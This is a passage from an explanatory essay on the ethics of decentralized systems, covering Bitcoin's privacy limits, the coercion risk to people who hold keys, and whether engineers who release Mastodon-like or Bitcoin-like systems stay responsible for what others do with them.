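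The protection has gaps similar to Mastodon's. The record of payments is public and permanent, so police who connect a name to one payment can often trace others. Most people buy and sell coins through companies that must obey the law. Mining is also concentrated, and in 2018 groups of miners run from China did most of it. Miners with more than half the computing power could reverse recent payments or refuse to record a particular person's payments, but they couldn't issue extra coins.

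Kidnapping exploits another weakness, the person who holds the key. Anyone who has Aya's secret key can spend her coins, and no bank can cancel the payment. A criminal who can frighten her into giving up the key doesn't need to break the encryption. Similarly, if a system has no head office to raid or sue, people who want to change it by force have a reason to go after the engineers who understand it.

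In *Underground Market*, Fujii had written about a government promoting digital money. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an economic stimulus package in the novel offers tax incentives for using electronic currencies. Bitcoin's users, by contrast, have adopted a currency that no state issues.

### Responsibility for a system without an owner

Fuzui could withdraw his ad blocker from sale, but the designer of a decentralized network or currency may be unable to withdraw or even correct it, because other people run their own copies. This raises the question of whether an engineer who gives up control of a system also gives up responsibility for it.

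One reason to think so is that it seems unfair to blame people for what they can't prevent. Nakamoto stopped posting in public in 2010, and Bitcoin went on without its inventor. Everyone who has used it since has chosen to. On this view, responsibility passes to whoever makes the decisions now. Shin Yang, whom David Greene interviewed for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an American digital rights group), runs an online community for sexual minorities in Taiwan on open-source software. She keeps as little data about members as possible, because she can't hand over what she never collected, and she judges members by how they behave, without demanding proof of who they are. Yang deserves the credit for this, not the programmers who wrote the software, and she would also have deserved the blame if she had sold her members' data.

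The opposing argument is that giving up control is a decision, and the engineer makes it while still in control. Someone who releases the brake of a truck at the top of a hill can't plead that the truck has no driver. Mastodon's developers faced a mild version of this problem in 2019, when Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, adopted their code. They objected publicly but couldn't forbid it, because they had released Mastodon under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose, and it was easy to foresee that people they disliked would use it too.

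They still had some influence. Many operators blocked Gab's server, and so did the makers of some Mastodon apps. Mastodon's license also requires anyone who offers a modified version to publish the changes. When Donald Trump's company built Truth Social on Mastodon's code in 2021 without publishing its changes, Mastodon complained, and the company released its code. After release, engineers can usually fix bugs, warn users and change the default settings of the next version.

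The argument against the engineer is stronger when the harm comes from the design. If Fuzui offered Oxpecker to people who risk arrest and left their private messages unencrypted, he would share the blame when an operator read them, even if he had never met the operator. He would be much less to blame if the operator had secretly altered the program to spy on people.

Keeping control isn't always the more responsible choice, either. If Fuzui built a switch to remove any account, he could use it against a stalker, but a government could order him to use it against a dissident, and kidnappers could force him to use it too. If he leaves the switch out, he protects the dissident but can't stop the stalker, and he ought to tell people about that limit before they join.

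Nakamoto has no password that lets him change Bitcoin's rules, so he had to think about their effects before anyone else used them. Minami, in "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act", is in nearly the opposite position, since he gets to run his own program again decades later.
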